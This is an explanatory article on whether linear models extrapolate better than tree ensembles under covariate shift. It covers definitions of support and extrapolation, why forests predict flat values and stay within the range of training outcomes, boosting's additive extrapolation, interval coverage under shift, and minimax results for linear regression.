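# Extrapolation under covariate shift: do linear models generalise better than tree ensembles?

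## What is covariate shift, and what exactly is claimed about linear models and trees?

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs of a predictive model between training and use, while the relationship between those inputs and the outcome stays the same. "Covariate" is the statistical word for an input variable, which machine learning calls a feature. Such shifts are common because people build models on the data they have and then use them in different conditions, such as on next year's patients or in a warmer climate. Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because developers usually test a model on a randomly chosen part of the original data, which resembles the data used for training.

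Many practitioners believe that linear models handle covariate shift better than tree ensembles do. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of shift and on what "better" means.

The source is the distribution that the training data come from, and the target is the distribution on which somebody uses the model. Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, define covariate shift by two conditions, which in slightly simplified notation are

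Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X) and Pₛ(Y|X) = Pₜ(Y|X),

where s marks the source, t marks the target, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with the same inputs. Under conditional shift the second condition fails: Pₛ(Y|X) ≠ Pₜ(Y|X).

For example, an estate agent might build a price model from sales in a district of small houses and then use it in a district of large ones. This is covariate shift if a house with given features fetches the same price in both districts, because only the mix of houses differs. If mortgage rates then jump and every house sells for a tenth less, the relationship between features and price has changed, which is conditional shift. The two shifts often occur together. The terminology also varies between papers. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in the distribution of inputs within each outcome class, P(X|Y),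 with the class proportions held fixed. P(Y|X) changes as a result.

### Rare inputs and absent inputs

Large houses might make up 2% of the source sales and 40% of the target sales, or they might be missing from the source altogether. Both cases count as covariate shift, but they pose very different problems.

When large houses are rare in the training data but not absent, the data still contain evidence about them. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, explain why even local averaging, which predicts at a point from the outcomes of nearby training points, can still learn in that region. The relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed, so the nearby training points have about the right outcomes on average. The shift only slows how quickly such points accumulate, which makes the prediction noisier for a given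 amount of data.

A modeller can also correct for rarity with importance weighting, which weights each training example by its density ratio, the target density of its input divided by the source density. Here the ratio is 40/2 = 20 for large houses and 60/98, or about 0.6, for the rest. The weighted training error is an unbiased estimate of the error on the target. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) describes this standard remedy and credits it to Shimodaira in 2000 and Sugiyama and colleagues in 2007.

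If the source data contain no large houses, there are none to weight. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the source support. At those inputs, even the meaning of "the relationship stays the same" is unclear. As *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) points out, the source distribution does not specify how Y depends on X outside the support, so an analyst has to assume a rule that the data alone may not identify. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) finds that existing measures of a change in Y given X are ill-defined when source and target have different supports, and replaces them with a measure that first pairs source points with target points.

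Oda (2026) points out in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* that a model's score outside its training support mixes extrapolation error with error from a changed relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The estate agent whose model fails in the new district cannot tell from the failure alone whether the houses there are unlike those in the training data or whether similar houses sell for different prices there.

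### What "outside the range" means with many features

With one feature, the training range runs from the smallest training value to the largest. With several features, the range can be defined in at least three ways, and a point can be inside it under one definition and outside it under another.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies a case in which they differ: predicting the effect of drug combinations from data on single drugs. Suppose every patient in the training data took either drug A alone or drug B alone, at any dose from 0 to 10 mg. The convex hull of the data is the shape a rubber band would take around the points, here a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

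| Dose of A, dose of B (mg) | Each dose within its own range? | Inside the convex hull? | Inside the source support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 12, 0 | no | no | no |
| 8, 8 | yes | no | no |
| 4, 4 | yes | yes | no |

A patient on 4 mg of each drug looks ordinary by the first two tests, but no training patient took both drugs, so the data contain no direct evidence of how the drugs interact. Šola and colleagues predict the outcomes of such combinations by assuming a particular structure for the interaction and the noise.

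Ecologists face this problem when they project where a species could live. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, observed that most methods for detecting extrapolation check each covariate separately and so miss new combinations of familiar values. *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas* calls a value beyond one variable's range "strict" extrapolation and a new combination "combinational". In *Assessing cetacean surveys throughout the Mediterranean Sea*, the area of extrapolation was larger for sea surface temperature, primary productivity and eddy kinetic energy together than for any of the three alone.

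The convex hull is a poor way to handle combinations once there are many features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the hull and cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi on points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the sample unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. They also applied a random projection to ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs, and found that 81% of the test images lay inside the training hull in 10 dimensions and 22% in 30. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) reports that a considerable share of points fall outside the hull with as few as 23 features and more than a million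 samples.

A hull test can therefore flag a large share of new points when no shift has occurred. It can also miss real extrapolation, because a support can have holes. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) created such holes by cutting connected regions out of the interior of the data's convex hull to use as test sets.

Distance to the training data may matter more than whether a point is inside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model may do better at a point just outside the hull but close to known points than at a point inside it where data are sparse. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) suggests defining extrapolation as prediction where training points have low density. This definition does not sharply separate rare inputs from absent ones, which are hard to tell apart in a finite sample.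 If one in 100,000 sales from the source distribution is a 400 m² house, such houses are inside the support, but a sample of 5,000 sales will probably contain none.

### How each model learns and predicts

To illustrate the methods, we use four invented sales, in which houses of 60, 80, 120 and 140 m² sold for 200, 220, 300 and 320 thousand. The descriptions below follow the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library.

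Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the features, ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* describes ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and outcomes. For the four houses this gives a price of 100 + 1.6 × area, in thousands, so the model predicts 252 thousand for a house of 95 m². Lin and colleagues stress that "linear" is relative to a fixed set of features. If the square of the area is added as a second feature, the model is still linear, although its predictions now follow a curve as area increases.

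Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes by passing the weighted sum z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure minimises the log loss, which grows steeply when the model gives a low probability to what happened, and usually adds a penalty on large weights.

A decision tree divides the input space by a series of thresholds. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the standard algorithm tries every feature and every midpoint between neighbouring values at each step, and keeps the split that makes the outcomes within each side most alike. It repeats this on each side until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth, and the final regions are called leaves. A tree fitted with squared error predicts the mean training outcome in each leaf, and a classification tree predicts the share of each class there. The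 best first split of the four houses is at 100 m², so the leaf containing the 95 m² house predicts 210, and the other leaf would predict 310 for a house of 101 m².

A random forest smooths such jumps by averaging many trees. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the trees differ because each trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training data, and each split may consider only a random subset of the features. One bootstrap sample of the four houses might include the 60 m² house twice and omit the 80 m² one. The best split is then at 90 m², so this tree predicts 310 for the 95 m² house. Averaging that with the earlier tree's prediction gives 260.

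Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and sums their predictions. For squared error, it starts from the mean outcome, here 260, and fits a small tree to the errors. In the example, the smaller houses average 50 below the mean and the larger ones 50 above, so the first tree's corrections are −50 and +50. The algorithm adds only a fraction of each correction, called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the predictions move to 255 and 265, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining errors. For other losses, each tree fits the negative gradient of the loss instead of the errors. In classification, the logistic function turns the sum of the trees into a probability, as in logistic regression.

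Every training sale affects the fitted line everywhere, including at house sizes with no sales, whereas a single tree's prediction for a new house uses only the training sales in its leaf. The claim about extrapolation is based on this difference.

### Three versions of one claim

The claim appears mostly as practical advice. scikit-learn lists as a disadvantage of decision trees that they are "not good at extrapolation", because their predictions are piecewise constant. The statistics blog freerangestats.info (2016) compared four methods on generated data and concluded that random forests and boosting could not extrapolate as one would intuitively expect, while linear regression and a neural network did passably. *When can a random forest perform terribly?*, an FAQ on Sebastian Raschka's website, gives two answers, one of which is prediction beyond the training window. In *Random Forest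 unable to predict outside of training data*, a post on a trading forum, Warren worried that using a forest to predict prices could mean losing everything in a crash like that of 2008.

*Recommendations for quantifying and reducing uncertainty in climate projections of species distributions* cites Barnes and colleagues, who found that more complex species models fitted better but failed to forecast skilfully. Lin and colleagues note that simple linear rules have sometimes matched more flexible methods in behavioural and clinical prediction. These findings don't settle which model is better under covariate shift, partly because people who claim that linear models generalise better mean at least three different things by it.

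Some who say that linear models generalise better mean that they have lower error on the target. Lin and colleagues argue that this may happen when data are finite, important factors go unrecorded, and the complex patterns in the source do not carry over to the target. They deny that linearity alone makes a model robust. Their argument is also more about conditional shift than covariate shift, because their main proposition holds the distribution of inputs fixed and lets the relationship between inputs and outcome change. They see no harm in using a nonlinear pattern when that relationship is stable, the training data adequately cover the target inputs, and the method is suitable.

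Others mean that linear models have a smaller shift gap, the loss of performance between source and target. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this claim for a close relative of the linear model, an additive model that sums smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. On 22 datasets, its performance fell less under shift than that of LightGBM, a popular gradient boosting program. They write in their abstract that the additive model "outperforms" LightGBM under shift, but their statistical test compared the two drops, and a smaller drop does not imply a lower error.

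Two invented models show why. The figures are average errors on house prices, in thousands.

| Model | Error on source | Error on target | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Random forest | 15 | 27 | 12 |

The linear model has half the gap but is still the worse choice for the target. Its gap is small largely because it was less accurate on the source data to begin with. For choosing a model to use in the new district, target error is what matters. The gap measures how well error on the source data predicts error on the target.

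Comparisons of gaps also depend on which models are compared. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly cite experiments on two-dimensional datasets in which random forests degraded less under covariate shift than single learners (models that are not ensembles). A weakness of a single tree therefore does not necessarily carry over in full to a forest.

The remaining version of the claim is that linear models fail more predictably. Šola and colleagues describe the behaviour of many modern models outside the training support as "often unstable and poorly understood", whereas anyone can use a linear regression's weights to work out what it will predict for a house of 500 m². But predictability can also mean that predictions stay within sensible limits, and trees may be better at this. Grisel (2018), in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list,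 noted that failing to extrapolate can be a benefit because it avoids predictions such as a negative age or a recommendation of six stars out of five. Testing this version also takes more data than testing the other two, because a single target dataset yields only one error and one gap per model. Comparing predictability requires many target datasets and a measure of how much each model's errors vary across them.

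## What does a tree ensemble predict beyond its training data?

A tree has a prediction for every input because its leaves cover the whole input space, and the outermost leaves have no outer boundary. In the tree that splits the four invented sales at 100 m², the upper leaf contains every larger house, so the tree predicts 310 thousand even for a house of 500 m².

Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, without noise, and a tree is trained on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10. If its last split is at x = 9, the outcomes in the last leaf run from 18 to 20 and their mean is 19, so the tree predicts 19 for every x above 9, including those beyond 10. Linear regression on the same data recovers y = 2x exactly.

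| x | Truth | Fitted line | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 15 | 30 | 30 | 19 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 19 |

More training data from the same range would barely help. Even if the last leaf shrank to the single point x = 10, the tree would predict 20 at x = 15 and miss by 10 instead of 11.

The flat part begins inside the range of the training data. Because scikit-learn places thresholds midway between training values, the last threshold is always below the largest value, and often well below it. *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) gives an example with data scattered around the line y = 3 + 0.3x for x up to about 100. A single tree made its last split at 84 and predicted 31 for everything above that, although the line reaches 48 at x = 150.

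*Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) describes a forest for predicting planet radii whose predictions have a much longer flat stretch. The predicted radius of one planet stayed constant for any star cooler than 4,500 K, although the training data included stars as cool as 2,560 K. That is not necessarily an error, since a forest also makes few splits on a feature where that feature has little effect.

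### Flat in one feature, not in the others

The argument extends to any number of features and trees. Let t be the highest threshold that any tree in the ensemble applies to some feature, and take two inputs that both exceed t on that feature and are identical on every other feature. Every split sends the two inputs the same way, so they land in the same leaf of every tree, and any sum or average of the trees gives them the same prediction. The same holds below the lowest threshold. It also holds for classification, because a constant sum gives a constant probability.

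The prediction can still change with the other features. Two houses of 500 m² in different districts may get different prices, but each gets the same price as a house in its district just above the model's highest area threshold. If calendar year is a feature, the model treats every future year like the most recent training years. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which uses boosted trees to model hard-drive failures, notes this limit for its own year feature.

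How much the flatness matters depends on how many inputs fall beyond the last splits. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) isolated the effect in models of ships' fuel use. To remove all noise, the researchers trained the models on the output of an engineering formula instead of reported fuel use. They then changed the ships' speeds at sea by between −20% and +10%. The linear models matched the formula exactly because its output was among their inputs. The tree ensembles departed from it at the ends of the range. Gradient boosting was the furthest off, while random forests and CatBoost, another boosting program, were much closer.

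These departures were too small to explain the models' nearly flat response to speed on the real data. Most of the altered records were still close to the training data. After a 10% rise in speed, about 5% of them were further from the centre of the data than the 95th percentile of the original records, which is the share expected with no shift. A flat response is therefore not proof of extrapolation.

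### Why a forest cannot leave the range of its training outcomes

A random forest has a further limit, which applies everywhere and not just beyond the last split. Each tree predicts an average of training outcomes, and the forest averages those averages. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the result as

ŷ(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ,

where y₁ to yₙ are the training outcomes. The weights depend on x, but they are never negative and always sum to 1. It follows that

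min yᵢ ≤ ŷ(x) ≤ max yᵢ.

No forest trained on the four sales can predict more than 320 thousand for any house.

Linear regression with an intercept also predicts a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights that sum to 1, but its weights can be negative. For a house of 200 m², the weights on the four sales, from the smallest house to the largest, are −0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. The prediction is 420 thousand, 100 thousand above the highest price in the data. The negative weights on the small houses allow the line to continue upwards.

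Zhang and colleagues used a forest to forecast corn yields in Iowa, which have risen over the years as seed and farming technology improved. A forest cannot predict a yield higher than any in its training data, and for 2015 its root mean squared error was slightly more than 10% above that of linear regression. This limit may not be the only reason for the larger error, since Zhang and colleagues also point to years that were hotter and drier than any in the training data.

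Flat predictions can cause errors even when the outcomes stay within the training range. In a simulation by the same researchers, the outcome was 10Z plus a function of ten other features. Z ran from 0 to 0.8 in training and from 0 to 1 in testing, and the forest's errors became large once Z passed 0.8. By their formula, an average case at Z = 1 has an outcome of about 16, which some training cases exceed. The forest could have predicted 16, but it had no splits between Z = 0.8 and Z = 1.

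### Why a boosted sum can

A boosted model adds corrections instead of averaging outcomes. With squared error, no single correction can be larger than the largest error it was fitted to, but several corrections can add up to a prediction outside the range of the training outcomes.

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the combination (1, 1) is missing from training. The three training outcomes are 0, 1 and 1. The table shows each step of boosting with one-split trees, starting from the mean outcome, with a learning rate of 1 to keep the numbers simple.

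| Stage | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1), not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After a split on x₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After a split on x₂ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After a split on x₁ | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Limit after many trees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The boosted model's prediction approaches the correct answer of 2 for a combination it never trained on. A forest's prediction cannot exceed 1, the highest outcome in the training data.

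This works because a tree with one split uses only one feature. As *Boosting Algorithms* (2008) explains, a sum of such trees is an additive model, with a separate contribution from each feature and no interactions. Any additive function F that fits the three training points must satisfy

F(1, 1) = F(1, 0) + F(0, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives the general rule for features with a limited set of values. If each combination of values is coded as a list of zeros and ones, an additive function is known exactly at any new combination whose code is a weighted sum of the codes in the data, with weights that sum to 1. The weights here are 1, 1 and −1, and a forest cannot assign a negative weight.

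This result depends on shallow trees as well as boosting. A tree with two levels of splits can put each of the three training points in its own leaf. Whichever feature it splits on first, (1, 1) then shares a leaf with (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the boosted sum there ends at 1. Popular boosting programs allow deeper trees by default, so users can't count on the additive answer.

The additive answer may also be wrong. Šola and colleagues note that an additive model makes it straightforward to predict new combinations but rules out interactions. If the true function were x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the training data would be identical, but the correct value at (1, 1) would be 3. Boosted one-split trees and linear regression on x₁ and x₂ would both still predict 2.

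Boosting can also predict impossible values because it adds corrections together. If either feature alone lowers an outcome from 1 to 0, boosted one-split trees predict −1 for the two together, even if the outcome is a count. On a SAS statistical software forum, a user named James described a boosted model that predicted negative values for a quantity that was never negative. Someone replied that boosting had no option to prevent this, and that he could replace negative predictions with zero.

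Boosted trees are still flat beyond their last splits. With both thresholds at 0.5, the model in the table predicts 2 at (5, 5), where x₁ + x₂ is 10.

### What happens to the uncertainty estimates

Standard tree methods do not warn users that a flat prediction may be unreliable, as a prediction interval that widened away from the training data would. A quantile regression forest, for example, keeps the training outcomes in each leaf and uses their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to form a 95% interval. In the y = 2x example, the last leaf gives an interval from about 18.05 to 19.95, and this interval is the same at x = 15, where the true value is 30.

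Disagreement among the trees of a forest, another common measure of uncertainty, has the same weakness, because once every tree's prediction is flat, the spread between them is constant. This matters in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's uncertainty to decide which experiment to try next. *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) found that choosing split points at random improved a forest's uncertainty estimates between training points but left them constant beyond the data. *BeBOP* (2023), a method for planning robot movements, adds a separate term to make the uncertainty grow.

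Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis tested how well such intervals hold up under shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Every method aimed at 95% intervals, and the researchers tuned all of them on source data only. They measured coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside the intervals, in three settings:

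- **No shift.** The test data were a random part of the source.
- **Soft shift.** The target concentrated on inputs that were rarer in the source, but for most datasets the two still overlapped.
- **Hard shift.** On five datasets, the target lay entirely beyond the source range of one variable, such as boat speed or the age of concrete. The other two had conditional shift, with overlapping inputs.

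The table gives mean coverage over the seven datasets for the five tree methods that always return an interval, and for two methods based on Gaussian processes. Width is the average interval width as a share of the outcome's range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantile model | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
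| NGBoost (boosted mean and spread) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Split conformal, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The tree intervals lost little coverage when the target inputs were rare in the training data, but a great deal when they were absent. In the worst cases, coverage was below the average under hard shift. On the Yacht dataset, the methods trained on slower boats and predicted the water resistance of faster ones. Resistance rises steeply with speed, and the tree intervals covered 0.00 of these cases. On the Energy dataset, which concerns the heating needs of buildings, they covered between 0.02 and 0.04. A quantile regression forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings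 with 40% glazing, the same value it had learned for buildings with 25% glazing. The actual average was 25.4 kWh/m².

Conformal methods, which are designed to guarantee coverage when the new data resemble the old, did not solve the problem. They set aside some source data, measure the model's errors on it and widen the intervals accordingly. Those errors come from inside the training range, so they can't be used to estimate how far a flat prediction will be from the truth outside it. One tree-based conformal method, which weights the set-aside data by an estimated density ratio, can return no interval. It returned none for 98% of the target points on the five extrapolation datasets, and Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response.

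### How Gaussian processes differ

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values are more strongly correlated at inputs that are closer together. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this correlation fades with distance. Far from the data, the training outcomes provide almost no information, so the prediction returns to a default value and the interval widens to a default width. *mlr3mbo* (2026), a paper on Bayesian optimisation software, says that Gaussian processes often give better-calibrated uncertainty than forests when data are scarce.

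Wider intervals can still be too narrow, or too wide to be useful. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process's intervals covered every target point in a naval gas turbine dataset, but they were about twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. On Yacht, even the conformal version covered only 0.32 of the target points. The choice of kernel made a large difference, and it was impossible to tell from the source data which kernel would work beyond the training range. A Gaussian process with such a kernel also does not continue a trend. In the glazing example, its prediction turned down to 21.9, further from the truth than the forest's.

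Lawal and colleagues did not include linear regression, so their results do not show that its intervals would have done better. The textbook interval for linear regression widens with distance from the training data, since a small error in the slope has a larger effect further out. But the calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear, and if it curves, the interval can miss as badly as a tree's.

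### When flat prediction is an advantage

The same benchmark contains evidence that continuing a trend beyond the training data can be worse than predicting a flat value. Under hard shift, the tree methods had the lowest average point errors, at 0.18 to 0.19 of the outcome range. The neural networks, which can continue a trend, had errors of 0.23 to 0.39. However, two of the seven datasets involved conditional shift rather than extrapolation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flat predictions.

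Shen and Meinshausen (2023) note in *Engression* that flat predictions can be desirable because they stay within the range of observed outcomes. They say this of tree ensembles in general, but it is guaranteed for forests and not for boosted trees.

Climate modellers have made use of this inability to extrapolate. A climate model cannot simulate every cloud, so it needs a rule for the combined effect of small-scale processes on heat, moisture and rain. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) trained a random forest to supply that rule. The forest could not predict negative rainfall, because its predictions were averages of training examples and none of those had negative rainfall. It also conserved energy exactly, since every training example did and the energy balance is a linear function of the predicted quantities. *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid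 processes for climate modeling* (2020) likewise reports a forest that never predicted negative rainfall at the surface. *Model calibration using ESEm v1.0.0* (2021), which presents software for approximating climate models, lists the inability to extrapolate as one of the two main attractions of forests.

Only part of this advantage is specific to forests. Ordinary least squares with the same inputs for every output would also conserve energy, because its predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes too. But it could still predict negative rainfall, because some of its weights can be negative. If a limit is known, a modeller can cut off any model's predictions there, as the SAS forum reply suggested, so a forest is more useful when the limits haven't been specified.

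A prediction that stays within the limits can still be inaccurate. A random forest's rainfall prediction for a much warmer climate will be physically possible but may be far too low. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* describes tree ensembles as implicitly assuming that the relationship is constant outside the support of the training data, just as a linear model assumes that its formula continues to hold. If the relationship levels off, the tree ensemble's assumption may well be closer to the truth.

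## What does statistical theory guarantee for each kind of model?

No method can guarantee accurate extrapolation without assuming something about the relationship between inputs and outcome. Suppose two possible relationships agree at every input in the source support but differ by 100 at some input outside it. Both produce the same training data, so a method makes the same prediction whichever is true, and that prediction is at least 50 away from one of them. The difference could be any size, so the possible error has no upper limit. More source data would not distinguish the two relationships, and neither would a list of the target inputs without their outcomes.

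An assumption about smoothness limits the error but does not remove it. Suppose noiseless data follow y = 2x for inputs from 0 to 10, and an analyst assumes only that the slope always stays between -3 and 3. The outcome at x = 15 is then somewhere between 5 and 35, and predicting 20 minimises the largest possible error, which is 15. A tree with very small leaves would predict about 20, so flat extrapolation is the cautious choice when the analyst assumes only a limit on the slope. But even unlimited source data would not reduce the largest possible error, which rises to 120 at x = 50.

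The error outside the support can shrink as data accumulate only if the analyst assumes a form for the whole relationship, as in a linear model.

### The error of a well-specified linear model

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of d features plus noise with variance σ², where the intercept counts as the weight on a feature that always equals 1. Linear regression estimates the weights from n source examples, and its error on the target can be derived in three steps.

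1. Noise in the training outcomes makes the estimated weights slightly wrong. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, give the covariance matrix of these errors as (σ²/n)S⁻¹. Here S is the source second-moment matrix, whose entries are the average products of pairs of features.
2. At an input x, the errors in the weights add up to an error in the prediction. Its expected square is (σ²/n)xᵀS⁻¹x.
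3. Averaging this over the target inputs gives

excess error ≈ (σ²/n) × trace(TS⁻¹),

where T is the second-moment matrix of the target and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. "Excess" means beyond the noise in the outcomes, which no model can predict.

Without a shift, T equals S and the trace is d, the number of weights. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the features vary in the target compared with the source. If the two matrices have the same principal directions, the trace is the sum of tᵢ/sᵢ, where tᵢ and sᵢ are the target and source second moments in direction i. If the target's second moment in one direction is 100 times the source's, that direction contributes 100 to the trace instead of 1.

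With a single feature and an intercept, xᵀS⁻¹x equals 1 + (x − m)²/v, where m and v are the mean and variance of the source inputs. If x is uniform on 0 to 10, then m = 5 and v ≈ 8.33. For n = 100, the standard error of the fitted line is

σ × √((1 + (x − 5)²/8.33)/100).

| x | Standard error, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 1.56 |

At x = 15, well outside the training range, the line is off by only about a third of the noise in a single outcome. At x = 50 the error is larger than the noise, but 10,000 examples would reduce it to about 0.16.

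The formula contains no density ratio. The weights are the same everywhere, so a model can learn them from data in one region and apply them in another. Suppose the target inputs are uniform on 10 to 20, so source and target overlap only at a single point and the density ratio is infinite on the target. The trace is then 14, compared with 2 under no shift, so an analyst would need 700 source examples to match the accuracy that 100 would otherwise give.

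The formula fails if the source data cannot determine one of the weights. In the earlier drug example, every training patient took either drug A or drug B, never both. If a linear model includes the product of the two doses as a feature, that feature is zero for every training patient. The matrix S then has no inverse, and models with very different weights on the product fit the training data equally well. Leaving the product out makes the formula work again, but it assumes that the drugs do not interact.

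### Could another method do better?

Statisticians often judge a method by its worst case, meaning its largest expected error over all the relationships the analyst considers possible. A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a smaller worst case.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that maximum likelihood on source data alone is minimax optimal in this sense, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. For linear regression with normally distributed noise, it is the same as least squares. The theorem also covers many other models with a fixed number of parameters, including logistic regression. The general version replaces S and T with Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an example reveals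 about the parameters.

The same model weights are correct for both distributions, so the best strategy is to estimate them as precisely as possible, and every source example helps with that. This is true even though the training error on source data is a biased estimate of the error on the target. Importance weighting can be useful when the model is misspecified, but here it mainly adds variance.

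Ge and colleagues work out the trace for normally distributed inputs. If each of d source features has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has the same variances but a mean at distance m from the source mean, the trace is d + m². With ten features and a distance of 5, the trace is 35, compared with 10 when there is no shift. For logistic regression, they study a shift of distance r in a direction that has no effect on the outcome, and the error still grows in proportion to d + r². This happens because the fitted model gives that direction a small weight by chance, and a large shift magnifies the effect of that weight on the predictions.

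The theorem applies only once the sample is large enough. In the example with normally distributed inputs, the required sample size grows in proportion to d, the number of features, when the shift is small, but to d³ when it is large. With ten features, a large shift could therefore require on the order of 1,000 examples.

With many features and limited data, the analyst can often do better by shrinking the estimated weights towards zero, which adds some bias but reduces the effect of noise. The most common method is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the least-squares fit. Lei and colleagues point out a weakness of this method under covariate shift. It shrinks the estimate most in directions where the source inputs vary least, because it multiplies the estimate in each direction by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, it keeps 91%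 of the estimate in a direction with sᵢ = 1 but only 9% in a direction with sᵢ = 0.01. This can cause large prediction errors if the target inputs vary strongly in the second direction.

Their own estimator multiplies the estimate in each direction by 1 − λ/√tᵢ, or by zero if that is negative, so it shrinks most in the directions that matter least on the target. When source and target have the same principal directions, its worst-case error is at most 25% above the lowest any method can achieve. They also construct an example in which ridge regression, even with the best tuning, has a worst-case error that is larger by a factor that grows as d^(1/4).

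In *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to any pair of source and target second-moment matrices. They assume a known limit on the size of the true weights and prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. The optimal estimator is again a linear transformation of the ordinary one, which can be found efficiently by minimising the sum of a bias term and a variance term. The method needs both matrices, which an analyst can estimate from inputs alone.

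These results are compatible with the optimality of plain maximum likelihood, which applies in a different regime, where n grows while the number of features stays fixed. In that regime the variance term shrinks, so there is less reason to accept bias, and the best transformation approaches no transformation.

Liu and colleagues also analysed stochastic gradient descent, which fits a model by small steps on one example at a time. It learns the directions with the most source variation first and leaves the others near zero. For a broad class of shifts this is optimal up to logarithmic factors, even though the algorithm uses neither matrix. In one of their examples, the target depends equally on the first d₀ directions, while the source variance in direction i falls as i^(−a). The bound on the target error stays flat until n reaches about d₀^(a+1), which is 1,000 for d₀ = 10 and a = 2, and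 then falls. A linear model's target error can therefore appear to stall while its source error keeps falling.

### Why local averaging needs nearby data

A local average predicts at x by averaging the outcomes of the training points within some distance h, so it has no weights learned in one region that it could apply in another. If a share p of the source inputs lies within h of x, the average uses about np points and has a variance of about σ²/(np). A smaller h makes those points more relevant to x but leaves fewer of them, which increases the variance.

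*A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) shows that when the density ratio has an upper limit b, n source examples are worth at least about n/b target examples. In the house-price example, the highest ratio was 20, so 5,000 source sales are worth at least about 250 sales from the target district. The error is larger than it would be without the shift, but it falls at the same rate as the sample grows.

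The rate itself can change when the source data thin out towards nothing in part of the target. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, introduced the transfer exponent to measure this. It is the smallest γ for which some constant C satisfies

Q(B(x, r)) / P(B(x, r)) ≤ C r^(−γ)

for every target input x and every radius r. Here P and Q are the source and target distributions of the inputs, and B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x. If the density ratio is bounded, γ is 0. If the target puts inputs on a flat plane through a three-dimensional cube that the source fills evenly, the density ratio does not exist, but γ is only 1, because every point of the plane has source data close by.

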